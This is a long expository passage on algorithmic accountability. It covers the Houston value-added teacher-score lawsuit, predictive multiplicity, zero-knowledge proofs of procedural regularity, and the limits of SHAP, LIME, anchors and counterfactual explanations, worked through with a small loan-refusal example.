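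Houston had paid bonuses based on value-added scores since 2007, and in 2012 it also began using them against teachers. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the district added low value-added scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of its ineffective teachers, whom it identified by a cut-off of −2.00 in their EVAAS results, and judged principals partly on whether they met this goal. The district never came close to the goal, but it removed 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 percent of the teachers it had labelled ineffective in the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

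The district's web page states that the scores were "never the sole factor" in a decision not to renew a teacher's contract, but the judge found that the record indicated otherwise. Some teachers had received letters proposing to dismiss them for a lack of pupil progress "as reflected by value-added scores", and the district had approved severance packages for dozens more on similar grounds. The union's president, Zeph Capo, identified twelve members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or took another post without going through dismissal proceedings, so none challenged the scores at a hearing.

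### Why nobody outside SAS could repeat the calculation

SAS treated its source code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district. Its motive is understandable, since a company that licenses software has little left to sell once competitors can copy it. The published equations were not enough to calculate a particular teacher's score, because there is no single EVAAS model. According to SAS's white paper, the choice of model depends on the available tests and on local policies and preferences, and anyone trying to reproduce a score would need to know all of those choices.

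Recalculating a score would also require results from the whole district, and in some grades and years from the whole state. Teachers received a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of teaching they had claimed for each. At most, they could look up results for pupils currently at their own school.

Suppose a clerk entered Tommy's fifth-grade result incorrectly. Correcting it changes the estimate for teacher E and, slightly, those for A and C, whose effects are part of the same sum. The new estimate for C changes how much credit C gets for other former pupils, and therefore how much is left for their current teachers. The correction can therefore change the score of a teacher who has never met Tommy. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's result because it would have to pay SAS to run the whole analysis again, and the new run might change everyone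 else's reports. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility".

This obstacle would remain even if SAS published its full method, because a Houston teacher's score comes out of the fitting process, and she cannot check it without everyone's records. Rotterdam's developers froze their formula before they scored anyone, so a recipient needed only the formula and her own record to check her score.

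The Berkeley economist Jesse Rothstein, one of the teachers' two expert witnesses, had more access than any teacher could get, but he still could not reproduce the scores. Under a protective order that took months to negotiate, he read SAS's code on a laptop at its lawyer's office in San Francisco. This account comes from the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*, a blog post by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, the other expert witness. She was not a neutral source, but the district conceded that teachers who tried to replicate their scores would fail. It also admitted that it had never audited the scores or paid anyone else to.

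### What the judge decided

The US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take anyone's property without due process of law. A teacher's job counts as her property while her contract runs, so a school district must follow a fair procedure before dismissing her. The federal courts that cover Texas require the district to tell her the reason in enough detail for her to show any error in it. The union argued that a score nobody can check does not meet this requirement.

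The district asked Judge Stephen Smith for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. A judge considering such a request must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. Smith refused the request on the due-process claim. He ruled that the claim deserved a trial but did not decide whether the district had broken the law.

Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted an independent test. The controllers had heard how the laboratory worked and been able to question its director, but the appeals court held that due process entitled them to run their own test. Smith thought the teachers were in the same position. The district had given them overviews of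 EVAAS and instructions for reading their reports, neither of which would help anyone find a mistake in a particular score.

The district made three further arguments. It said that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said that if secret scores were incompatible with due process, the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". (European courts have faced a similar conflict over credit scores.) The district also said that the Constitution did not require replication to the last decimal point. Smith answered that the scores went to two decimal places, and that an index of −2.01 put a teacher in a worse category than −1.99. Finally, the district argued that a hearing officer was free to disregard the score. Smith found this impossible to believe, given the district's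 target for removing low scorers.

The teachers lost their other three claims. The first was that the scores bore no rational relationship to the goal of employing effective teachers. The legal test is very lenient, and Rothstein had agreed under questioning that EVAAS scores correlate with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising pupils' test results. Smith held that governments may use blunt tools that produce only marginal results. The teachers also argued that the system was unconstitutionally vague. Smith replied that they knew they could lose their jobs over a low score, and that a rule can be unfair or prone to error without being vague. Their last claim was that the district violated the Equal Protection Clause by making supervisors match their classroom ratings to the scores, which the district denied. Smith thought the facts were open to dispute, but that even if the practice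 existed, it was not the kind of unequal treatment the clause covers.

The two sides settled in October 2017. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release by the national teachers' union, AFT, the main term is that the district will not use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge them. The district also agreed to create a panel with faculty members to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it. The settlement does not rule out value-added scores that teachers can check, although Capo said that no contractor was willing or able to provide them.

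Houston still rates teachers partly on pupils' test results, which make up 35 percent of the rating in the evaluation system that Houston ISD (2025) published for 2025–26. The district also publishes the points for each level of performance. A maths teacher can now count how many of her pupils met a growth target, but her points depend on how she ranks among other teachers. For growth in the second half of the year, the 40th percentile earns 13 points and the 39th earns 11, so she still needs other teachers' results to check her percentile. From 2026–27, returning teachers' pay depends on their rated effectiveness, according to Houston ISD's *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained*.

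### What recalculation would have missed

Smith's comparison with a drug test works well as an argument against secrecy, but a second drug test checks more than a second run of SAS's program would have. A second laboratory would have tested the urine again and might have found no cocaine. If the teachers had been able to rerun the program on the same data, they would have got the same scores, whether they taught well or badly.

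In a footnote, Smith defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method, with the right data and properly working software. He wrote that whether the score measured effective teaching was a separate question. Recalculation could have exposed a pupil listed under the wrong teacher, a mistyped test result or a bug. The district acknowledged that mistakes could happen.

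Even a perfect recalculation would have left other problems. The district acknowledged in its guide that by the last year of the old state test, so many pupils were doing well that EVAAS could not measure growth at the highest levels in certain subjects. A teacher whose pupils already scored near the maximum had almost no room to show a gain. Rothstein found that in some grades and subjects, teachers with unusually high-scoring pupils were very unlikely to earn high ratings, and that this remained true under the new tests.

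He also found that teachers of pupils who were still learning English were substantially less likely to show added value. The scores alone cannot show whether these teachers were less effective or the model was biased against them. That would require other evidence, such as whether a teacher's rating changes when she moves to a different kind of class.

The teachers could therefore pursue their claim about the arithmetic but not their claim about the measure. This division has some merit, since judges are poorly placed to choose between statistical models and voters can replace a school board. But it leaves a teacher with no remedy if her score is calculated correctly but SAS's method is biased against classes like hers.

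### Different models, different ratings

Rothstein could not recalculate the EVAAS scores, but he ran another value-added model on Houston's data and got "quite different rankings and scores", according to the National Education Policy Center. Amrein-Beardsley argues that this should not happen if both models capture how effective teachers are. She is right that two conflicting ratings of the same work cannot both be correct, but the comparison does not show which model was wrong, because nobody has an independent record of how good each teacher was.

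The district produced a similar result by accident. Until 2012 it compared pupils' growth with the distribution of scores across Texas in 2006. It then switched to a comparison with the rest of the state in the current year, just as the state introduced a harder test. Some schools went from green to red on the district's colour scale, and staff asked how this could happen when teaching had not changed much. The district answered that Houston had been gaining on the 2006 standard for years, so it had expected far more red under the new one. SAS offers both standards as legitimate options, so a school's rating could depend on a choice that had nothing to do with its teachers.

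This is the same problem as predictive multiplicity in machine learning, where equally accurate models make conflicting predictions. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), recent work has focused on measuring how far these models disagree.

Two equally accurate models can still disagree about many people. Suppose each makes the right yes-or-no prediction for 80 of 100 claimants. They disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong, so the number of disagreements can range from zero, if they make the same 20 mistakes, to 40, if their mistakes do not overlap. At 95 percent accuracy, they can disagree about 10 claimants at most. This fits a finding in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical predictions, that more powerful models conflict less when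 the extra power makes them more accurate.

To measure how much models conflict about one person, an authority needs a set of comparable models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) describes how to build one. The developers train many models on slightly different data, for example by drawing random samples from the old records, and also vary the settings and the random starting points. They keep only the models with high accuracy. The paper stresses varying both the data and the settings, since otherwise the developers will miss some of the conflicts. If an office retrains its model ten times with only new starting points and finds no disagreement, that is weak evidence that there is none.

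*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines several measures that one can then calculate. In the earlier example, the benefits office refused a woman because a model put her chance of finding work at 71 percent, above the limit of 60. Four other equally accurate models might give her 55, 64, 58 and 66 percent. A second claimant might get 93 percent from the office's model and 90, 95, 91 and 92 percent from the others.

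| Measure | Woman at 71 percent | Claimant at 93 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement: pairs of models that decide the case differently | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Discrepancy: other models that contradict the one in use | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Prediction range: gap between highest and lowest estimate | 16 points | 5 points |

The office can defend the second refusal, but not the first, against the complaint that it depended on the choice of model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats such a conflict between models as a possible ground for reversing the decision.

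These measures are harder to apply to teachers. The benefits office can eventually check who found work and discard models that predict badly. Houston could not check its value-added model this way, because nobody observes a teacher's true effect. It could have asked how many of its teachers would keep their rating under another defensible model, but it would have had to argue about which models were defensible.

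One response is to combine the models' predictions and refer a case to a person when the predictions differ too much. The medical study found that combining models with an option to abstain reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. Some differences between models may be useful, because if every employer used the same model, an applicant it underrated would be rejected everywhere. This benefit is small for a claimant who can apply to only one benefits office.

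Officials may also ignore the differences. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on multiplicity generally compares models without testing whether their disagreements affect final decisions. Its field experiment in selective college admissions randomly assigns which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees. If applicants fare better when the reviewer sees the higher score, the choice of model has affected the outcome. A school district could run the same test with its principals.

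### Proving that a secret rule was applied

Smith saw a choice between protecting SAS's secrets and upholding the teachers' right to check their scores. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), published the same year, proposes a partial way to avoid this choice. Authorities would have to prove that they apply the same predetermined rule to everyone, even if they never publish the rule. The paper calls this procedural regularity.

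The authority begins with a cryptographic commitment. It feeds its program and a random key into a mathematical function and publishes the short string of characters that comes out. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the program, but if the authority later reveals the program and the key, anyone can run the function again and check whether the string matches. It won't match if the authority has changed even one character of the program. Without the random key, an outsider who suspected that the secret was an income limit could try every plausible limit until one produced the published string.

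After deciding a case, the authority publishes two more commitments, one to the data it used and one to the outcome. Kroll and colleagues label the commitments A for the rule, B for the data and C for the outcome. These commitments alone do not show that the rule, data and outcome have anything to do with each other.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the program in A, applied to the data in B, gives the outcome in C. Roughly, the authority's computer rewrites the calculation as a long list of small equations and proves that it has hidden numbers that satisfy all of them. The check tests random combinations of the equations, which would almost certainly reveal even one false step. Anyone can run the check without seeing the program or the data. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order the authority to open the envelopes.

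A rule that involves chance also needs random numbers that can be reproduced. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US diversity visa lottery, which awards about 50,000 visas a year. Its software appeared to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would pick different winners and nobody could verify the first. They propose generating all the random numbers from one recorded starting value, or seed. The State Department could draw the seed at a public ceremony so that it could not choose one that produced the winners it wanted. A language model whose answers vary from run to run would also need a recorded seed.

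Proofs take far more computing time than the decisions themselves. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) estimates that general-purpose methods require 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computing as running the program. Methods designed for machine learning are faster. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the time to prove one output of a well-known image classifier has fallen from 88.3 seconds to 2.2, while proving the output of a language model with 8 billion parameters takes 150 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word). In a test for *zkComposer* (2026), a smaller language model produced 64 tokens in under a tenth of a second, but the proof took 147.7 seconds on the same machine, about 1,560 times as long. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined sold such proofs, and concluded that they remain impractical for the largest models.

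Many public-sector models are tiny by comparison. Scoring one person with Rotterdam's 500 trees takes at most about 5,000 comparisons and additions. Even with a millionfold overhead, that would be 5 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. EVAAS would be harder, because the proof would have to cover a calculation on a whole district's test records. SAS might save some work by proving only that its final estimates satisfy the equations, rather than proving every step it took to find them.

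If SAS had adopted this scheme, a teacher could have confirmed that the company used the same program for everybody and did not alter it after seeing the results, but not that the data were correct. If the file listed a pupil she had never taught, the proof would still be valid, because a commitment locks in the data, including any errors. The proof would also not reveal a bug in the committed program. Smith's definition of an accurate score included the right data and properly tested software, so the proof would have met only part of it. The teacher would still have needed access to her own records and an independent expert to inspect the code.

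She would not have received an explanation either. She could be certain that SAS's program produced −2.01 from the district's data without knowing which pupils or years had lowered the score. Kroll and colleagues accept this limit, and write that a consistently applied rule may still be bad policy. But their method can prove some facts about a secret rule, such as that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. Rotterdam could not have offered that proof to everyone it scored, because reversing the gender on a person's record often changed the result.

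## A refused loan: what explanation methods tell the applicant

If nobody can follow a lender's model, the lender can still run a second program that computes an explanation of each decision. The best-known kinds of these post-hoc explanations are SHAP, LIME, anchors and counterfactuals. A very small example shows what each gives a refused applicant and what she might wrongly conclude from it.

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will not repay a loan, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.45. The model uses two yes-or-no facts: whether the applicant has a low income, and whether she has recently defaulted on a debt. Half of all applicants have a low income, half have a recent default, and the two are unrelated, so a quarter of applicants fall into each combination.

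| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.1 | Approve |
| Low income only | 0.2 | Approve |
| Recent default only | 0.3 | Approve |
| Both problems | 0.8 | Refuse |

Nadia has both problems, so the bank refuses her. This model is small enough that the bank could send her the full table. But a model with 20 yes-or-no facts would need a table of 1,048,576 rows, so lenders use explanation methods instead.

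### SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a score among the facts used to calculate it. It starts from the average score of all applicants, here 0.35, and works out how much each fact about Nadia contributed to the rise from that average to her score of 0.80.

The answer depends on which fact comes first. Low-income applicants score 0.50 on average, so if Nadia's income comes first, it raises the expected score by 0.15, and her default then adds 0.30. Applicants with a recent default average 0.55, so if the default comes first, it adds 0.20, and her income then adds 0.25. SHAP averages each fact's contribution over both orders, which gives 0.20 for low income and 0.25 for the default. Added to the starting 0.35, these contributions give exactly 0.80.

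Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula for a model with d facts:

Contribution of fact j = sum over all sets J of other facts of [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

Here v(J) is the average score when the facts in J are fixed at the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among applicants, and |J| is the number of facts in J. The fraction is the share of possible orders in which the facts in J, and no others, come before the fact whose contribution is being calculated. With two facts, it is always one half. With 20 facts, each contribution is a sum over 524,288 sets, so software usually estimates it.

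Without the default, Nadia would score 0.2 and get the loan. But she could easily take 0.25 to be the amount her default adds to her score, and conclude that without it she would score 0.55 and still be refused. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, and was not designed to predict what happens if she changes something.

### LIME: a simple formula for nearby cases

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) shows how the score responds to changes near one person's file. The program makes altered copies of the file, runs the lender's model on them, and finds a simple formula that fits the resulting scores. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original. As Babic and Cohen (2023) set out in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

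Sum over altered files z of closeness(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + complexity(g)

where f is the lender's model and complexity might be the number of facts that g uses. With only two facts, we can leave complexity out. Suppose the program gives Nadia's own file a weight of 9, each file with one fact changed a weight of 3, and the file with both changed a weight of 1. The best linear formula is then

Score ≈ −0.125 + 0.40 × low income + 0.50 × recent default

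This puts Nadia at 0.775 instead of 0.8, which is close. It puts an applicant with neither problem at −0.125, which is impossible.

Babic and Cohen argue that errors like this are unavoidable, because a formula that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", since the reasons come from a second model that had no part in the decision. This criticism applies more to LIME than to the other methods, because SHAP's contributions add up to the model's score and a counterfactual describes a decision the model would make.

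They also point out that mathematics does not settle how to measure closeness. If the program weighted all four files equally, the two effects would be 0.30 and 0.40. Both sets of numbers are correct answers to slightly different questions, and someone at the bank has to choose between them.

### Anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor is a rule that is enough, or nearly enough, to settle the decision. Its precision is the share of people meeting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant, and its coverage is the share of all people who meet it. For Nadia, "low income and recent default" has a precision of 100 percent and a coverage of 25 percent. "Recent default" alone covers 50 percent of applicants, but only half of them are refused. The first rule only restates what is in her file, but she does learn from it that the bank refuses everyone with a low income and a recent default.

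A counterfactual describes a similar file that would have led to a different decision. Nadia has two equally close counterfactuals. The bank would have approved her if she had no recent default, or if her income were not low. The method was designed to tell people what would have changed the outcome without revealing the model's inner workings, and they can understand it without knowing statistics. In 2025 the European Union's highest court hinted that this kind of information might satisfy a lender's duty to explain.

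### Another model, the same explanations

Suppose the original bank uses model A, and a rival bank with the same mix of applicants and the same cut-off uses model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.1, approve | 0.5, refuse |
| Low income only | 0.2, approve | 0.0, approve |
| Recent default only | 0.3, approve | 0.1, approve |
| Both problems | 0.8, refuse | 0.8, refuse |
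| SHAP for Nadia | Income 0.20, default 0.25 | Income 0.20, default 0.25 |
| LIME effects for Nadia | Income 0.40, default 0.50 | Income 0.40, default 0.50 |
| Perfect anchor for Nadia | Both problems | Both problems |
| Closest counterfactuals for Nadia | Remove either problem | Remove either problem |

Model B refuses people who have neither problem, which is absurd. Yet Nadia would get the same score and the same explanations from either bank. (The constant in the LIME formula would be −0.175 instead of −0.125, but that would mean nothing to her.)

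The SHAP values match because the differences between the models' scores cancel out in the averaging. Model B's average score is also 0.35. Its average is 0.40 for applicants with a low income and 0.45 for those with a default, so Nadia's income adds 0.05 if it is counted first and 0.35 if it is counted second, which again averages 0.20. More generally, lowering both single-problem scores by the same amount, however large, and raising the no-problem score by twice that amount leaves Nadia's SHAP values unchanged.

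Suppose she spends two years paying off the debt and finding a better job, then applies again. Model A scores her at 0.1 and she gets the loan. Model B scores her at 0.5 and she is refused, although she would have been approved if she had fixed only one problem.

A learned model can contain senseless rules like model B's, even though no bank would design them on purpose. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, up to 16 questions deep, on German Credit, a standard set of records on 1,000 loan applicants. The tree rejected one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. It was right on 68 percent of the test cases. Approving everyone would have been right more often, since 70 percent of the applicants were good risks, so ordinary testing should have ruled the tree out. A tree limited to three questions was right 73 percent of the time.

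### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation tells a loan applicant beyond her score. They start with all the models the bank might be using, given what she already knows. Her score rules out every model that would have given her a different score. They call an explanation non-trivial if it then rules out at least one more model.

That test is very easy to pass, so they add a stricter one based on other people's scores. It starts with a random sample of applicants and a list of every pattern of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if it shortens this list for some samples that have a real chance of being drawn. If it never does, the applicant has learned nothing about how the model treats anyone else, or how it would treat her with a different file.

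Nadia's SHAP values pass this test if she knows that the model uses only these two facts and knows how common they are. Before the explanation, an applicant with neither problem could have scored anything from 0 to 1. The SHAP values narrow that range to between 0 and 0.5. They also imply that an applicant with only one of the problems scores at most 0.35, so with some algebra she could prove that fixing either one would be enough. Subtracting 0.25 from 0.80 would lead her to the opposite conclusion. She still could not tell whether she would be refused after fixing both.

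The results are much worse for models that use many precisely measured facts, such as exact incomes and dates. Günther and colleagues prove that the common explanation methods are completely uninformative if the model might be arbitrarily complex, but become informative if the applicant knows the model is simple enough.

| Explanation | Uninformative | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score at the applicant's file, which LIME approximates | For smooth models in general | If the slope is limited and can change only gradually |
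| SHAP | For decision trees of any depth | For trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | For trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | For trees with a known maximum depth, or if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | For trees of any depth and for smooth models, if it is just some file with a different outcome | For trees with a known maximum depth, or if no closer file has a different outcome |

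The proof for SHAP uses the fact that a person's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and on the scores of people who match that person exactly on at least one fact. If incomes are recorded finely enough, a random sample will contain nobody who matches Nadia exactly on income or anything else. A tree without a depth limit can put each person in the sample into their own small leaf, give them any score, and use its remaining leaves to produce Nadia's SHAP values. A tree with at most K questions on any path has at most 2^K leaves, so it can't give each person a separate leaf if the sample has more than 2^K people.

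A perfect anchor avoids the problem because every file in the region it covers gets the same decision. A counterfactual also avoids the problem if the lender can guarantee that no other counterfactual is closer, since every file closer to the applicant's must then get the same decision as the applicant. Most software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

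If one SHAP explanation is uninformative, a thousand of them add nothing to what anyone could learn from the thousand scores alone. This is true even if the lender is honest and calculates everything without error.

An explanation given to an applicant should come with a guarantee. The lender could state the maximum depth of its decision tree, or prove that no smaller change would have led to approval. It could also report the counterfactual file's score and a limit on how fast scores can change, so that the applicant could work out how far she could miss the target and still be approved.

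These theorems concern tables of facts about people, not text or images. They also concern certainty, so an uninformative explanation may still be a good guess about a sensibly trained model, and Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations can be useful for finding bugs. Passing the test doesn't mean very much either. Rotterdam's 500 trees, with up to nine questions each, could be combined into a single tree up to 4,500 questions deep. Because that depth is limited, SHAP would count as informative, but the proof relies on samples of about 2^4,500 people. The paper leaves open how much an explanation reveals, as opposed to whether it reveals anything.

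### Methods that disagree

People using these methods noticed problems long before anyone proved the theorems. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it favouring approval.

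Even model B can produce this kind of contradiction without any mistake in the calculations. Omar has neither problem, and model B refuses him with a score of 0.5. In his SHAP explanation, his adequate income raises his score by 0.10. Learning about his income first lowers the expected score from 0.35 to 0.30, but learning about it after his clean record raises it from 0.25 to 0.50, and the average of −0.05 and +0.25 is +0.10. A LIME formula that weights all four files equally shows adequate income lowering the score by 0.10, because people with adequate incomes average 0.30 and people with low incomes average 0.40. With the 9, 3, 3 and 1 weights, centred on Omar's file, LIME shows his income raising the score by 0.20.

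Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods. If two explanations each list their five most important facts and have three in common, their feature agreement is 0.6. Rank agreement counts only facts in the same position on both lists. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 facts about each applicant, than on criminal-justice records with seven facts about each person. They disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about a simple regression. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the 11 most important words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. But on images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95.

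The researchers showed people who work with these methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, participants either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can adjust when they train a model. Reducing it would spare a bank the embarrassment of conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is good. All four methods agree about Nadia under models A and B, yet an applicant who trusted them could still work for two years and be refused again.

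### Explanations in the lender's hands

A lender may also have reasons to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided by race or gender alone, then disguised them so that the explanations looked harmless. Their German Credit model judged applicants only by gender. After the disguise, LIME ranked an unrelated factor, loan payments relative to income, as most important in 91 percent of test cases, and SHAP did so in 85 percent.

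The German Credit model built to fool SHAP made the same decisions as the openly discriminatory one in only 80 percent of cases, although the one built to fool LIME matched it every time. An investigator could also expose a model that decides by gender without any explanation method, simply by comparing the approval rates of men and women. The study is therefore a strong argument against accepting a lender's explanations as proof that the lender does not discriminate, but it does not show that discrimination is undetectable.

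*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a lender can avoid complaints without any such trickery. A complex model's output has no uniquely correct explanation, so the lender can choose among many defensible ones until it finds one that the applicant cannot dispute. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of Kenji, a rejected job applicant. The employer's model would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. Both counterfactuals are true, but if the employer sends him only the one about experience, he will go and get more experience instead of contesting the decision.

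Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, worry that explanations can be too persuasive. The duty to give reasons works largely by disciplining the person who must give them, and they point out that an explanation generated afterwards cannot discipline a model, so it does little for the quality of the decision, due process or people's autonomy. In their view, explanations for the people affected succeed only at strengthening the decision-maker's authority, that is, at persuading those people to accept the outcome. This is too sweeping about due process, since a counterfactual explanation can occasionally reveal a false record that the applicant then corrects. But it is a good reason not to judge explanations by how satisfied applicants are with them.

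### Changing the next decision or reversing the last one

Nadia might accept that the refusal was correct and want the bank to tell her how to get a loan next year, which is called recourse. Or she might believe that the refusal was wrong and want the bank to give her evidence good enough to demand a reversal, which is called contestability.

Counterfactuals are mainly a tool for recourse, and they work reasonably well for that if the advice is practical. Telling an applicant that she would have been approved if she were three years younger does not help her. A counterfactual can also ignore how facts are linked. For example, taking a second job to raise her income might mean dropping the course that would have led to a better job. The advice is also only as good as the model's behaviour on files similar to the changed one. Nadia can safely follow either of her counterfactuals exactly under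 both models, but following both together is unsafe under model B.

The facts that help an applicant contest a decision are often useless for recourse. Applicants cannot change their race to get a loan, but they have strong grounds to contest a refusal if the lender would have approved the same file from a white applicant. Huang and Grote therefore doubt that a single counterfactual can serve both purposes.

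Selbst and Barocas argued that people could contest decisions by comparing explanations with their intuitions about what should matter. Freiesleben and colleagues find that this comparison proves less than one might hope. The applicant who would have been approved for 1,382 but not for 1,344 could fairly object that such similar requests should get the same answer. If so, the model must be wrong about at least one of them. But the mistake may be the approval, in which case the refusal should stand.

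The same reply applies to LIME. In that case, LIME also showed that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances, which is surely backwards. But Freiesleben and colleagues show that a model can get the direction of an effect wrong and still make the right decision. In one of their examples, a person's true chance of a good outcome is 0.6 and rises with a certain measurement, while the model's estimate is 0.8 and falls with it. Both figures are above the cut-off of 0.5, so the model's decision is still right. An anchor can also conflict with a sensible rule about who deserves a loan, but this shows only that the model decides some similar case wrongly.

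They conclude that these methods can show that a model makes an error in a nearby case, but not in the decision at hand, even if the applicant's intuitions are correct. Since most models have errors somewhere, this is a weak argument for reversing a particular refusal. For example, if Nadia discovered that model B refuses people with neither problem, she would have excellent evidence that the model is bad, but the bank could reply that the model had judged people with both problems correctly.

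The argument is convincing about reversal, but an applicant can also ask for a review. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to start a review. If a model approves larger loans more readily than smaller ones, that seems a good enough reason for a person to look at the file again. Forbidden grounds are also an exception. If changing only an applicant's race would have changed the outcome, that can justify a challenge whether or not the prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside such ethical objections.

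### Three better grounds for a challenge

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should, by a lender's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision: conflicting predictions from equally good models, wrong data, and relevant facts that the model left out.

Conflicting models are the most novel ground, and the benefits claimant at 71 percent had a complaint of this kind. Suppose the bank's training procedure could equally well have produced any of ten models, of which six refuse an applicant and four approve her. The correct decision is either to refuse or to approve. If it is to refuse, four of the ten models are wrong, and if it is to approve, six are. So a model picked at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her. In general,

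Chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

This assumes that the data about her are correct. The lender should also draw the models at random and without looking at her file, so that it can't select models that match its decision.

The smaller of two shares can't exceed one half, so this result alone can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It also measures the reliability of the procedure, not of the particular decision. Suppose nine models would approve the applicant and the bank uses the only one that refuses her. The formula gives a minimum of only 10 percent, although she seems to have a much better case than the applicant with a six-to-four split. Her case rests on the nine equally good models that contradict the bank's, and its strength depends on how often such majorities are right. Such a conflict may sometimes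 be a reason to reverse a decision, but the theorem doesn't establish when.

Wrong data is an applicant's strongest ground for contesting a refusal. If Nadia's default belongs to someone else with the same name, her correct score is 0.2 under model A and 0.0 under model B, and both banks should approve her. She can prove the record false without understanding either model, but she needs to see it, and the bank needs to run the model again with the corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the model is correct, and a bank can hardly deny that assumption while it keeps using the model.

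A counterfactual is a poor way to find errors in an applicant's file. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about that ratio might alert her, but she might just as easily receive one about her savings. It would be easier and more reliable for the bank to show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

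Correcting an applicant's data does not fix a model that is wrong about people like her. If the bank had also recorded Nadia's income incorrectly, her true file would show neither problem. Model A would approve her, but model B would give her 0.5 and refuse her again.

The last ground is evidence the model never considered. Suppose Nadia defaulted because her employer went bankrupt owing her three months' wages, and she has repaid everything since. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible predictions from more facts lead, on average, to no more mistakes than the best possible predictions from fewer. This gives the bank a good reason to listen to her, but it doesn't establish how much her story should count. The model has no input for unpaid wages, so nobody can calculate whether 0.8 should fall to 0.6 or to 0.2. Nadia has to persuade a person, who has to use their own judgment.

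The three grounds also require different amounts of work from the lender. Showing Nadia her data takes very little. Considering new evidence takes staff time, and would probably favour applicants who are good at presenting a case. Testing for conflicting models requires the lender to train and check many models it does not intend to use. All three give Nadia something to argue about, which a SHAP value of 0.25 does not.

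### Letting applicants put their own questions to the model

Huang and Grote propose letting applicants choose the counterfactuals themselves. The lender would let each person submit a limited number of altered versions of their application and see what the model would have decided. The lender could then no longer select a convenient explanation, and applicants often know things about their own situation that a lender would not think to test.

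One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejection after personality tests led to a discrimination lawsuit. He needed to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. A counterfactual saying that a doctorate would have got him one might have been equally true, but would have been no use to him.

The method works very well on Nadia's problem. She submits a file with neither a low income nor a default. Model A approves it and model B refuses it, so a single question shows a difference between the models that none of the four explanations showed. This does not contradict the theorems that explanations may add nothing to predictions, because each answer to a question is a new prediction.

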